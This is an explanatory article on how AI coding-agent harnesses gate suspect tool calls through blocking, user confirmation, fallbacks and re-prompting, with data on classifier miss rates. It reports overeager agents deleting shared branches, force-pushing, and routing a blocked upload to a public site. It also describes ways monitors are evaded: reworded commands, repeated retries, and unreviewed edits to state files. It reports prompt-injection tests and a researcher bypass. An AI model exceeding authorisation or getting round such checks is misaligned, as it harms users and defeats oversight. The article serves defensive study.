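# How AI agent systems handle suspect tool calls: blocking, user confirmation, fallbacks and repair by re-prompting

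## Suspect tool calls and the four ways to respond

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act, for example by running a shell command, sending an email, making a payment or deleting a file. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and gives its arguments, and ordinary software then carries it out. Many agent systems check each call before running it. If a call looks suspect, the system can block it, ask the user to confirm it, run a safer alternative, or ask the agent to correct it.

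Blocking a suspect call protects the user's files but may leave the job unfinished. Asking the user to confirm the call can protect the files and still let the job finish, if the user reads the question. Checks sometimes flag good calls, so each response also has to handle those.

### The agent loop and the gate

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents follow much the same pattern. The user's request goes into a prompt, together with instructions and a list of the available tools. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final answer or a tool call. If it produces a tool call, the surrounding software, called the harness, runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model answers without a tool call.

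Anthropic gives an example in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code. A user asks the agent to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests and sees three failures, then opens the source file and the test file, edits the source, runs the tests again and reports that they pass. A bigger job can involve a chain of dozens of tool calls.

The model only writes text, and the harness acts on it, so the harness can hold any call before it takes effect. The text that the harness returns is also the model's only source of information about what its call did. If the harness ran something else, or nothing, the model has that information only if the harness includes it in the returned text.

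A gate acts while the harness holds the call. It has a detector, which judges the call, and a policy for handling calls that the detector flags as suspect. The detector may be a fixed rule, a trained classifier or a second language model. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing gates, and one of its example rules shows both parts. When the agent is about to transfer money, the detector tests whether the recipient is outside the user's family. If so, the policy is to ask the user to inspect the transfer. AgentSpec rules can also run after an action has returned its result or when the agent finishes, but only a check before the action can prevent its effects.

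### Mistaken calls and unauthorised calls

A call can be suspect because it is a mistake or because the user never authorised what it does. Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, work on mistakes. They list five kinds of hallucinated tool call:

- a call to a tool that does not exist;
- a call to a real tool that does not suit the request;
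- a call with an invalid argument;
- a call with a required argument missing;
- "tool bypass", where the model makes up an output that it should have obtained from a tool.

Tool bypass is out of a gate's reach, since it leaves no call to hold.

A simple lookup catches invented tools, missing arguments and arguments of the wrong type. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (Iyer, 2026) describes such a checker. It looks for the tool's name in the registry, the list of tools the agent has. It then confirms that the tool declares every argument in the call, that no required argument is missing, and that each value has the right type and range. An invented tool called wipe_disk fails the registry lookup, and a payment whose amount is "lots" fails the type check. The checker needs no second model and, by construction, never rejects a well-formed call. However, it misses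 calls whose arguments belong to a different tool but happen to fit, because only the intention behind the call makes it wrong and the registry doesn't record that. Iyer scripted 400 calls with borrowed arguments, and 61 of them passed every check.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous that the user has not authorised. It may be overeager and take a step towards the user's goal that the user would not have approved. It may misjudge how far an action reaches, for instance by treating a shared resource as a test copy. It may follow a prompt injection, meaning instructions that someone has planted in a file or web page for the agent to read. Or the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own, which Anthropic had not seen in practice when it wrote the post.

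One case in the post comes from the company's incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". In Git, the standard system for tracking versions of code, a branch is a separate line of work. Local branches are stored on the user's machine, and remote branches are stored on a server that colleagues may share. The agent listed the remote branches, selected some by matching a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The tool existed and the arguments were valid, but the user may have meant only the local branches, and the deletion was irreversible.

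No lookup settles what the user meant. The best evidence is the user's own words, and these were vague. Anthropic resolves the vagueness against the agent: whatever the agent chooses by itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so a request to clean up branches does not license a batch deletion. A designer could draw the line elsewhere, and would get more finished clean-ups along with more lost branches.

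The two grounds overlap. In another of the company's cases, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name. If that job belongs to a colleague, a gate could catch the error by looking up the owner. But if the user has three jobs running, only the user knows which one to cancel. This difference limits the choice of response. When a fact is wrong, the gate often has the information the agent needs to correct it. When authorisation is in doubt, only the user has the missing information, so the agent would be guessing again on a second attempt. After a prompt injection, the agent's next proposal may also serve the attacker.

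### Who decides what happens next

The four responses differ most clearly in who decides the next step after the detector flags a call. Wang and colleagues formally define each response by what it does to the trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions in the run so far.

When the policy blocks a call, the harness does not run it. The harness then either ends the session (halt) or lets the agent go on with the task (deny and continue). AgentSpec halts by replacing the planned action with a "finish" action. In the branch case, the remote branches are not deleted, and either the session ends or the agent learns that the deletion was refused and continues with whatever else it can do.

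With confirmation, the harness pauses the call until the user permits or rejects it. In the formal version, τ stays as planned if the user permits the action, and the run ends if the user does not. In the branch example, the user sees the delete command and the names of the branches it would remove. If the user approves, the command runs as written; otherwise, no branches are deleted.

A fallback is an action that the gate runs instead of the agent's call. The designer chooses it in advance, either directly or by writing a rule that selects it. Here the gate might run a command that lists old remote branches without deleting any, so the user can go through them.

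In repair, the gate returns the call to the agent with feedback so that the agent can propose a corrected one. In AgentSpec, the agent is told that it has broken a rule and plans a corrective action from that observation and the user's original request. AgentSpec's formula does not include a second check on the corrective action. Full repair needs one, because otherwise the agent could propose the same deletion in different words. In the branch case, the gate returns the call with feedback that the request did not mention remote branches and that a narrower call is needed. The agent then proposes deleting two local branches whose work is already in the main code, and the detector examines that call before the harness runs it.

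Deployed software offers similar options. Anthropic's documentation describes hooks, which are checks that a user or organisation can attach to Claude Code. A hook that runs before a tool call can allow, deny or defer the call, or ask the user to confirm it. It can also rewrite the call's input. Deferring applies to unattended runs. The program exits with the call pending and resumes when someone has answered.

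| Response | Who decides the next step | AgentSpec (Wang and colleagues) | Claude Code hooks (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | the policy | stop | deny |
| Confirmation | the user | user inspection | ask, defer |
| Fallback | the designer, in advance | predefined action | rewritten input |
| Repair | the agent, again | self-examination by the model | deny, with a message asking for a corrected call |

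Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, divides the responses differently, proposing six interventions beyond allow and deny: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and rollback. Escalation to a human is a form of confirmation, and modifying a call's arguments by rule is a fallback. Narrowing reduces what the agent may do, so it affects more than the single call. Rollback undoes the effects of a call that has already run.

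Confirmation can also lead to the other responses, because a user may answer with more than yes or no. Under Anthropic's guide for developers, the user can approve a call with changes, reject it with a reason, suggest an alternative or give the agent a new instruction. A user who changes "delete" to "archive" has picked a substitute, but this still counts as confirmation because the gate passed the call to the user to decide.

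### A denial with a reason, and a deletion that was not one

The last row of the table can be hard to apply. Suppose a gate denies a call and returns the reason, and the agent reads it and tries something else. This looks like blocking because the policy ended the call, but it also looks like repair because the agent then decided again. This is normal in Claude Code, where, according to Anthropic, the model usually responds to a rejection by trying another approach or reporting that it could not proceed.

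Blocking and repair differ in whether the agent is asked to correct the call. Blocking closes the call, and the agent may drop the step, take another route or finish. Repair keeps the step open and prompts the agent for a better version of the same call. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) prints a message from its enforcement system, FORGE, after a blocked email. The message explains that the email would leak sensitive data under the influence of untrusted input, and suggests sending no email to external addresses. This is blocking despite the suggestion, because no corrected email to the same outside address would be acceptable. Telling the agent that a payment lacks its recipient and asking it to resubmit the payment is repair.

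Some designs are close to the boundary between blocking and repair. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for holding agents to set procedures, distinguishes a hard stop, which ends the run, from a soft block, which returns a structured error and leaves the agent free to correct itself. The soft block is a case of deny and continue because it permits a correction without requesting one. A milder setting withholds the call and returns a warning, but if the agent's very next call is identical, the system treats the repetition as a deliberate override and runs it. That may be sensible for a procedural slip, where the agent could be right and the rule wrong, but it would be a poor defence against an injected instruction, which only has to make the agent repeat the call. If a "blocking" condition in an experiment lets the agent try again, some of the measured benefit may come from repair.

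In the other hard case, the agent tries to delete a file, but the harness moves it to the trash and returns the result that a successful deletion would have produced. This is still a fallback, because the designer chose the substitute in advance. But the agent has only the harness's reply to go on, so it may tell the user that a confidential file is gone when it is still in the trash, or count on disk space that was never freed. The harness can avoid this by adding a line to its reply that says the file was moved.

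If a call is rewritten, the detector may also have approved a different call from the one that would run. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier approves or denies calls in place of the user. Anthropic explains that the system can deny a call that a hook has rewritten because the review covered the model's input, not the input the hook returned. A substitute from a short, fixed list needs less scrutiny than one that a script assembles from the agent's arguments.

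### How often a flag is right

In Healy and colleagues' method, the system applies a preset policy when the detector's score passes a threshold. The policy may be blocking, user confirmation, a fallback or repair by re-prompting. Their experiments test only the detector, so they don't show which response works best.

The detector reads the model's internal activations, the numbers that its last layer computes, while the model is writing a call. A small classifier turns these into a probability that the call is hallucinated. Healy and colleagues tested it on three open models doing calculations in areas such as personal finance and health, and accuracy ranged from 72.7% to 86.4%. These figures overstate how well it works, because most calls were not hallucinated. In the best case, with the model GPT-OSS-20B, 587 of 2,411 calls were hallucinated, so a detector that never flagged anything would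 have been 76% accurate. The actual detector caught 53% of the hallucinated calls. With Qwen-7B, never flagging would have been 83% accurate, compared with the detector's 74%. Two slower methods, which have the model answer several times and compare the calls, reached 93 to 95% accuracy on the same three models. The labels are also rough, because a call counted as hallucinated if it differed from a reference call after some tidying of format, and Healy and colleagues concede that two different calls can be equivalent.

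About a quarter of the calls in that best case were bad. The share may be far smaller in ordinary use, which would make a flag less likely to be correct. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, of which 20 are bad. A detector with 90% recall flags 90% of the bad calls, or 18. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags about 100 of the 9,980 good calls. So about 15% of its flags, 18 of roughly 118, are correct.

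In general, if *b* is the share of calls that are bad, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

*rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When *b* is small, the share of flags that are right depends mostly on the false positive rate. Perfect recall would raise that share only from 15% to 17%, whereas a false positive rate of 0.1% would raise it to 64%. The detector that Healy and colleagues built for GPT-OSS-20B wrongly flagged about 3% of good calls. In their test, 86% of its flags were right, but if only 20 in 10,000 calls were bad, about 3% would be. Anthropic reports that auto mode has a false positive rate of 0.4% on real traffic and a false negative rate of 17% on a small set of overeager actions. Even with those error rates, only about 29% of flags would be right at the same frequency of bad calls.

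Flags are more reliable where bad calls are common. Iyer wrote prompts designed to provoke hallucinated calls, and Llama-3.1-70B produced them on 57% of attempts when it wrote its calls as free-form text. At that rate, about 99% of flags from the detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would be correct. A gate's designer therefore needs some idea of how often the agent errs or is attacked before deciding how much to trust a flag.

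When an agent is mostly well behaved, flags are often wrong, and every response has to allow for that. With the 118 flags above, halting at each flag could end 100 sound sessions to stop 18 bad calls. Denying the call and letting the agent continue does less damage, provided the agent can find another route. User confirmation produces 118 prompts, and because the right answer to 100 of them is yes, the user may get into the habit of approving and miss the other 18. A fallback would give some users a list of branches when they had clearly asked for a deletion. Repair re-prompts the agent to fix 100 correct calls, and an agent that trusts the feedback may replace a correct call with a wrong one. The two bad calls that the detector missed run whichever response is used.

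## Blocking: refusing a call and letting the agent continue

After denying a call, a gate can halt the session or let the agent continue. It can also issue a hard denial, which the user cannot lift by approving the call. All of these policies stop a bad call that the detector flags, but they differ in how much the user loses when the detector flags a good one.

### What a wrong flag costs

A false positive does the most harm when the system halts, because the rest of the session is lost. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's auto mode wrongly flags 0.4% of good calls. If a system halted at every flag and each good call carried that risk independently, a session of *n* good calls would finish without a false halt with probability 0.996ⁿ. That is 67% for 100 calls and 37% for 250, so halting would cut off nearly two thirds of good 250-call sessions. It could also stop the agent halfway through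 a change, for example after it has renamed a function in half the files that use it.

With deny and continue, the same false positive blocks only one call. Anthropic chose this policy for auto mode because the agent usually finds an alternative, so the error doesn't end a long task.

That depends on the agent having an alternative. If a user asks for a force push, which overwrites the shared history of a branch, and the gate refuses it, nothing else the agent can do will be what the user asked for. Auto mode also treats chained commands as a single action, so a denial can block harmless commands along with the suspect one.

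A hard denial prevents the user from correcting a false positive by approving the call, which is the usual remedy. Auto mode has a built-in hard rule against data exfiltration, which means sending code, secrets or other private data to an outside destination. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a user who wants to send such a file has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. OpenAI (2026) has similar rules for its own staff's use of Codex. Administrators block every request to the text-sharing site pastebin.com, and employees cannot override administrators' requirements. An engineer with a harmless snippet to share has to find another site or ask an administrator. This inconvenience is reasonable if the organisation would refuse the action even to someone who sincerely wanted it.

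"Hard" describes how the gate treats approval, and a hard rule can still miss cases. Claude Code has two kinds of hard rule. The first matches the text of a call against a pattern and blocks it before the classifier runs. This requires no judgement, but the agent can write the same operation in a form that the pattern does not cover. Anthropic warns of this problem for patterns that trigger a confirmation prompt. For example, a pattern for commands beginning with "git push" does not match if an option stands between the two words. The second kind is a rule written in ordinary prose, which the classifier applies. Such a rule can cover an upload however the agent words the command, provided the classifier recognises it as an upload.

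### The path of a call through auto mode

Anthropic described auto mode's design in March 2026 and made it the default for individual and team plans in August. Most calls never reach the classifier. A fixed allowlist lets through tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading files and searching text. Users can also add rules that allow, forbid or require confirmation for a class of actions. Auto mode suspends the broadest "allow" rules, such as one that permits every shell command or any Python script, because they would keep the commands most able to do damage from reaching the classifier.

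Edits to files inside the project folder also pass without review. Anthropic reasons that reviewing them would slow down routine coding and that the user can inspect them later through version control. The classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services, file operations outside the project and the launch of subagents (further agents that take on part of the job).

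The classifier is a language model with written instructions. It compares the call with a list of block rules, more than twenty by default, then looks for exceptions and for signs that the user authorised the action. To save time and money, it works in two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no in a single token, with instructions to err towards blocking. If the answer is to block, the model receives the same input again with instructions to reason carefully. The gate denies the call only if the second answer is also to block.

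The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic strips out the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot get a call approved by claiming, for example, that the user had already agreed to it. It also strips out tool results because they can contain planted instructions. If a web page contains an instruction to upload a password file, the classifier never receives the page, but it can still judge that nothing in the user's messages calls for the upload. A separate probe scans tool results before the agent gets them and adds a warning to anything that looks like an injection.

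When Anthropic also gave the classifier the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on overeager actions. With the tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested. With the input Anthropic chose, the classifier cannot check where a detail came from. If the agent cancels job abc123 and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up. Auto mode is therefore better suited to catching unauthorised actions than hallucinated arguments.

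The current documentation from Anthropic keeps this structure but differs from the March design in several details.

| Part of the gate | March 2026 | Current documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Edits inside the project | pass without review | pass, except for protected files such as Git's own data and shell start-up scripts |
| Classifier's input | user messages and tool calls | also the project's standing instructions and, before a command that could discard work, whether unsaved changes exist in Git |
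| Classifier model | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 by default |
| Reason sent with a denial | a reason | usually just the name of the matched rule |
| Unattended run that reaches the limit on denials | the process ends | the agent keeps working |

Claude Code can now also have Anthropic's servers review calls as part of the session's ordinary model requests. If the servers review a session but return no verdict on a call, perhaps because the check timed out, Claude Code denies the call. This prevents unreviewed calls from running, but it also denies some harmless calls only because no verdict came back.

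### After a denial

When auto mode denies a call, it tells the agent to respect the boundary in good faith by looking for a safer path and not trying to get around the block. Anthropic gives examples from its own staff's use. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode refused and asked the user what to do next. In another, a user wanted read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. Anthropic reports that in each case the agent found a safer path or checked with the user.

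An agent can get past some denials by supplying the missing information, which is close to repair. For example, the classifier blocks a forced deletion if the target is a variable whose value it cannot determine. The block clears if the agent writes out the full path.

The danger of letting the agent continue is that a bad course of action gets more than one chance. If the detector misses a share *m* of bad calls and the agent tries *k* variants with independent outcomes, at least one gets through with probability

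1 − (1 − *m*)ᵏ.

At the 17% miss rate that Anthropic reports for overeager actions, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is 43% for three tries and 98% for twenty. These figures assume that attempts are independent, but in practice a classifier that recognised one deletion will probably recognise the next, which lowers the risk. But the agent has also read why the gate refused the earlier version, and it may find a wording that passes without being any safer.

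The retry budget exists to limit this. After 3 denials in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the user approves the call, auto mode resumes. Users cannot change either number, but they can open a list of recently blocked actions at any time and let the agent retry one.

Random errors rarely exhaust the budget. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 good calls to produce twenty false denials. But errors often share a cause. If the classifier's input doesn't show that a storage bucket belongs to the user's company, the classifier may refuse every upload to that bucket, and the session quickly reaches three denials. Anthropic tells users to treat repeated denials as a sign of missing context and to list their trusted services in the settings.

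An unattended run has no user to ask. In the March design, Claude Code ended the process when the denial budget ran out, so deny and continue became a halt. Under the current documentation, the flagged call is blocked and the agent continues. An overnight job no longer ends because the classifier lacks a fact about the company's servers. However, the count of denials also no longer stops an agent that keeps trying to reach a forbidden result. The classifier still has to refuse each attempt, and the formula above shows how this can fail over many attempts.

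### Why most misses were about consent

In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions: 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary work, 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, and 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts.

| | Good calls blocked (ordinary work) | Overeager actions missed | Exfiltration attempts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
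| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage can only release calls that the fast filter has flagged, so it can only lower false positives and raise misses. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common bad calls are. If 20 in 10,000 calls are bad, the reasoning stage prevents about 800 false denials and lets through about two more bad calls. For an agent under constant attack, the fast filter alone might be better.

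The 17% figure is uncertain. It corresponds to about 9 misses in 52, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also contains only actions that somebody noticed. Overeager actions that the employee and every later check missed may be harder for a classifier to catch too.

Anthropic found that in most of the misses, the classifier had correctly identified the dangerous action, such as a force push or a deletion, but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. In one case the user had said "Clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, a set of proposed changes to shared code. The classifier treated this as permission for a force push, which the user had not mentioned. It could also treat approval of one action as permission for a similar one later in the session.

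The classifier can usually tell from a command what it will destroy, but it has to infer how much the user permitted from a few loose words. The reasoning stage probably makes this error more likely, because its task is to clear false alarms, and it often clears them on the grounds that the user asked for the action. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm.

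*Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defences for agents, suggests that auto mode gives the user's words a lot of weight. To obtain verdicts on chosen calls, the researchers wrote each call into the system prompt, the developer's instructions to the model, so that the agent would propose it. When they put the same instruction in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every call they presented. A gate based on consent should do this if the user wrote the message and understood it. But a user who pastes in text from somewhere else may give it authority without meaning to.

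Subagents create the same problem inside the system. A subagent receives the main agent's instruction where a user's message would be, so whatever it does seems authorised. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the subagent starts, while it can still compare the task with the user's request, and reviews the subagent's work when it finishes.

The current rules require more explicit consent. Hard rules come first, and no request overrides them. Other block rules can be overridden by listed exceptions or by a message in which the user directly describes the exact action. For example, "you can force-push" does not authorise a force push, because the user has to name the branch. The approval normally covers one action.

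A user can also forbid an action in conversation. If the user tells the agent not to push, for instance, the classifier will block pushes that it would otherwise allow. The classifier looks for such instructions in the transcript each time, so an instruction can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space. Anthropic therefore recommends a standing "deny" rule to anyone who needs a guarantee.

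### Ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 prompts in which consent is hard to judge because the user's aim is clear but the exact target, the reach of the action or the level of risk is not. The tasks come from DevOps, the day-to-day running of software systems: cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing old build files. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and they compared how auto mode handled each one with a reference judgement of whether it was authorised.

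Auto mode let through 81.0% of the unauthorised actions (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). One reason is that 36.8% of all actions were file edits inside the project, which auto mode allowed without sending them to the classifier. The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it judged, missing 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocking 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the study, gives the counts needed to work out where the misses occurred. Of the 253 actions, 142 were unauthorised. Of these, 51 were file edits that went through without reaching the classifier, which approved 64 of the rest and blocked 27. The classifier also blocked 22 acceptable actions, so only 27 of its 49 denials were correct. If it had also checked the file edits and missed the same share of them, the overall miss rate would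 have dropped only from 81% to about 70%.

Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between Anthropic's 17% and the 81% in this test to the workload, and say the two figures do not contradict each other. AmPermBench places authorised and unauthorised targets side by side and deliberately leaves the boundary vague. More than half of the actions in it were unauthorised, a far higher share than would be expected in ordinary work. Anthropic's 52 cases were actions that people had already recognised as going too far, so they probably included more blatant ones. Agents in AmPermBench also often edited files because the usual command-line tool was missing, which increased the share of actions that escaped review. The 81% is more relevant to users who give vague instructions about shared systems than as an estimate of how often auto mode fails on a typical day.

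Machine Heart also reports that the overall miss rate fell from 94.4% to 77.6% as the prompts widened the action's reach from a single object to a whole class of objects. It reports that false positives rose from 9.2% to 34.8% when the prompts changed the setting from low-risk development to a shared environment with more at stake. The classifier was evidently responding to signs of danger, since it let small unauthorised actions pass and blocked authorised ones that looked risky. This fits Anthropic's own account of the misses.

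Edits inside a project folder skip the classifier on the assumption that they are easy to review and affect only that folder. This assumption fails when a file controls something else. In the tasks about removing build files, agents edited the files that recorded the system's state and achieved the same effect as the missing command. Auto mode missed 92.9% of the unauthorised actions in that group of tasks. According to the current documentation, edits to protected files go to the classifier, but the protected list consists mainly of Git data, shell and editor settings, and Claude Code's own configuration. A state file like those in the benchmark would still skip the classifier unless it was on the list.

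### Hardening and attack tests

Later in 2026 Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, to find attacks that the classifier missed. In a two-week pilot, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and passed a set of successful ones to Anthropic. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository was public and whether it held uncommitted work. It also gave the classifier explicit rules about where sensitive data may go.

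Apollo then tested the new version on attacks it had withheld. The classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Over the shared and withheld attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This combined figure slightly overstates the classifier's performance, since Anthropic had studied some of the attacks. The improvement on the withheld set is better evidence that the changes generalise. Anthropic gives no false positive rate for the hardened version, so how often it blocks legitimate actions is unclear. The attacks were also deliberately malicious, so the 7% miss rate is a poor guide to how the classifier handles the vague requests in AmPermBench.

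Evidence from ordinary use is harder to interpret. Anthropic graded sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. People choose their own mode and may use manual approval for riskier work, so some of the difference could come from the tasks. The difference is consistent with a controlled study in which auto mode stopped far more dangerous commands than paid testers did. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included at least one denial. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the gate is effective without slowing legitimate tasks, but the figure doesn't show how many of those denials were mistakes.

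Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test resistance to prompt injection. The firm wrote 72 scenarios with planted content meant to make the agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking data or committing fraud, and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode.

The gate accounts for only a small part of that result. With no permission checks at all, an average of 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the same models, which left auto mode almost nothing to stop. The test is more informative about Auto-review, the counterpart to auto mode in OpenAI's agent, Codex. With the model GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review cut the attack success rate by about two thirds, from 19.03% with full access to 5.83%. Anthropic notes that OpenAI had since released a new version of Auto-review that might do better. Trajectory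 Labs used its own browser connection for both agents and left out the protections that each company builds into its browser extension.

Zero successes in 720 attempts would normally put the true success rate below about 0.4%, with 95% confidence. But these were ten repetitions each of 72 scenarios, and repetitions of one attack tend to succeed or fail together. Counting each scenario only once puts the upper limit closer to 4%. The attacks were also fixed beforehand, and the firm had optimised them against an older Claude model, not auto mode. Willison (2026), an independent commentator on AI security, wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted more independent confirmation. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reported that, at the end of August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got past auto mode in up to 80% of his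 attempts, and that Anthropic told him the behaviour was working as designed.

### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. It follows the same policy of deny and continue but selects calls for review differently. Codex works inside a sandbox, which limits the files a command can change and whether it can reach the network. Anything the sandbox permits runs without review. To go outside the sandbox, the agent must ask for approval, and with Auto-review a second agent answers instead of the user. According to OpenAI's documentation from May 2026, the user was still the default reviewer and Auto-review was optional.

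Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. The agent continued by a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts. The proportions depend heavily on the sandbox, since a tighter one would send more harmless actions to review.

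Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable solution after a denial in more than half of cases. This gives a rough rate for the recovery that Anthropic describes as usual. A substantial minority of denials do not end that way, so with deny and continue, a false positive causes little disruption on average but not every time.

The reviewer gets more information than Anthropic's classifier does. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, its input includes the agent's visible messages and relevant tool outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks. With that access, it could check whether job abc123 came from a real search result, which Anthropic's classifier cannot do. But it is also exposed to the agent's justifications and to any instructions planted in the tool outputs. We can't tell from the Trajectory Labs test which design is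 better, because the agents tested with the two gates differed so much in how often they fell for an attack before a gate was involved.

After a denial, Codex gives the agent the reviewer's reasons and tells it not to seek the same outcome by a workaround. The agent must find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask. If the review times out, Codex instead tells the agent that the lack of an answer does not prove the action unsafe. Codex aborts a turn (the agent's work on a single user message) after 3 denials in a row or 10 among the turn's last 50 reviews. Any result other than a denial resets the count of consecutive denials, so the second limit is needed to catch an agent that mixes refused requests with harmless ones.

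The user can select a denied action and approve one retry of that exact action. The retry still goes through the reviewer, which receives the approval as context and can refuse again if the policy does not let users override that kind of denial. Codex therefore has ordinary and hard denials too, but the user may find out which kind a denial is only after trying to override it.

The reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox that users had also approved. The remaining 0.9% approximates a false positive rate only if those users were right to approve. In synthetic tests the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that aimed to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data. When injections aimed at destructive deletions and data tampering were included, it caught 90.2%, although Trębacz and colleagues considered many of the additional misses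 too minor to block. The 90.3% is not directly comparable with the 83% that auto mode caught in March, because OpenAI used synthetic cases and Anthropic used real ones.

OpenAI's own testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues do not expect such a system ever to give firm guarantees. They also warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer cannot block it.

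## User confirmation: what an approval covers

When auto mode reaches its limit on denials, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Many other agents ask from the start. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of 21 production agent systems pause to let a person decide on individual operations. But a call may do more than the user meant to approve.

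### Clarifying questions, notifications and plans

Clarifying questions and notifications don't obtain the user's approval for an action. A clarifying question settles the goal. If the agent asks whether "old branches" includes those on the shared server and the user says yes, the agent knows where to look, but the user hasn't seen which branches it will pick or agreed to delete any of them. A notification, such as "deleting four remote branches", needs no answer. Silence after it isn't consent, because the user may not have seen it.

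The user approves a plan before the work starts. For example, they might agree that the agent will list the remote branches and delete those untouched for a year, although nobody knows yet what the list will contain.

ITPro's *Everything you need to know about OpenAI's new agent for ChatGPT* describes an agent that narrates what it is doing, may ask for missing details, and requests permission before consequential actions. Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* describes a browser agent that can act independently within a plan after the user clicks "Approve plan", but still checks before sensitive steps such as downloading a file. In a different panel of the same product, the agent may start by asking a question or two, but the user's answers don't replace the approval it then requests before each action.

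### Four conditions for an approval

An approval authorises an action if:

- the user can see the action's effect;
- the approval names this action and its scope;
- the action that runs is the one the user approved;
- the answer comes before any harm.

If the prompt for the branch deletion shows only a shell command with a pattern such as "release-*", even a careful reader can't tell how many branches match, or that one of them holds a colleague's unfinished work. To make the effect visible, the prompt has to list the branches, show that they are on the shared server and mark any with work that exists nowhere else.

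Sometimes a tool call's effect depends on earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor, and the tool, recipient and file name all look right.

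Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of confirmation prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Volunteers who saw a short description of the action scored 57.1% on comprehension. The score was 67.9% when the prompt included the exact arguments, 76.7% when it also included the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps, and 81.7% when it also stated the combined effect in a sentence or two. Unsafe approvals fell in the same order, although the benefit of stating the combined effect was statistically uncertain. The median decision took 16 seconds with the shortest prompt and 33 with the fullest.

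An approval is also limited in scope. A user who agrees to delete four named branches has not agreed to delete a fifth that fits the same pattern, or to run the command again next month. A request to "clean up old branches" doesn't specify which branches or mention deleting them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page warns against similarly vague prompts, such as "Check my email and handle everything".

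Even a precise approval can go wrong if something changes between the prompt and the user's click. The agent might alter the arguments, or the command might delete all branches that match a pattern, which the shell expands only when the command runs. A matching branch created while the user was reading the prompt would then be deleted too. The harness can prevent this by expanding the pattern into a list of names before it asks, then deleting only those branches, and only if nobody has added work to them since.

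*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a general version of this check. Its gate puts the proposed action into a standard form, verifies that every authorisation refers to that form, and uses up the permission when the action runs. *Janus* (2026) also ties each approval to the proposal that the user was asked about. This doesn't help if the proposal is false. In tests with loan requests, Janus paid out several loans after the model's declaration understated the request, because it doesn't compare declarations with their source. A confirmation prompt should therefore take its facts from the call and from records of earlier steps, not from the agent's description.

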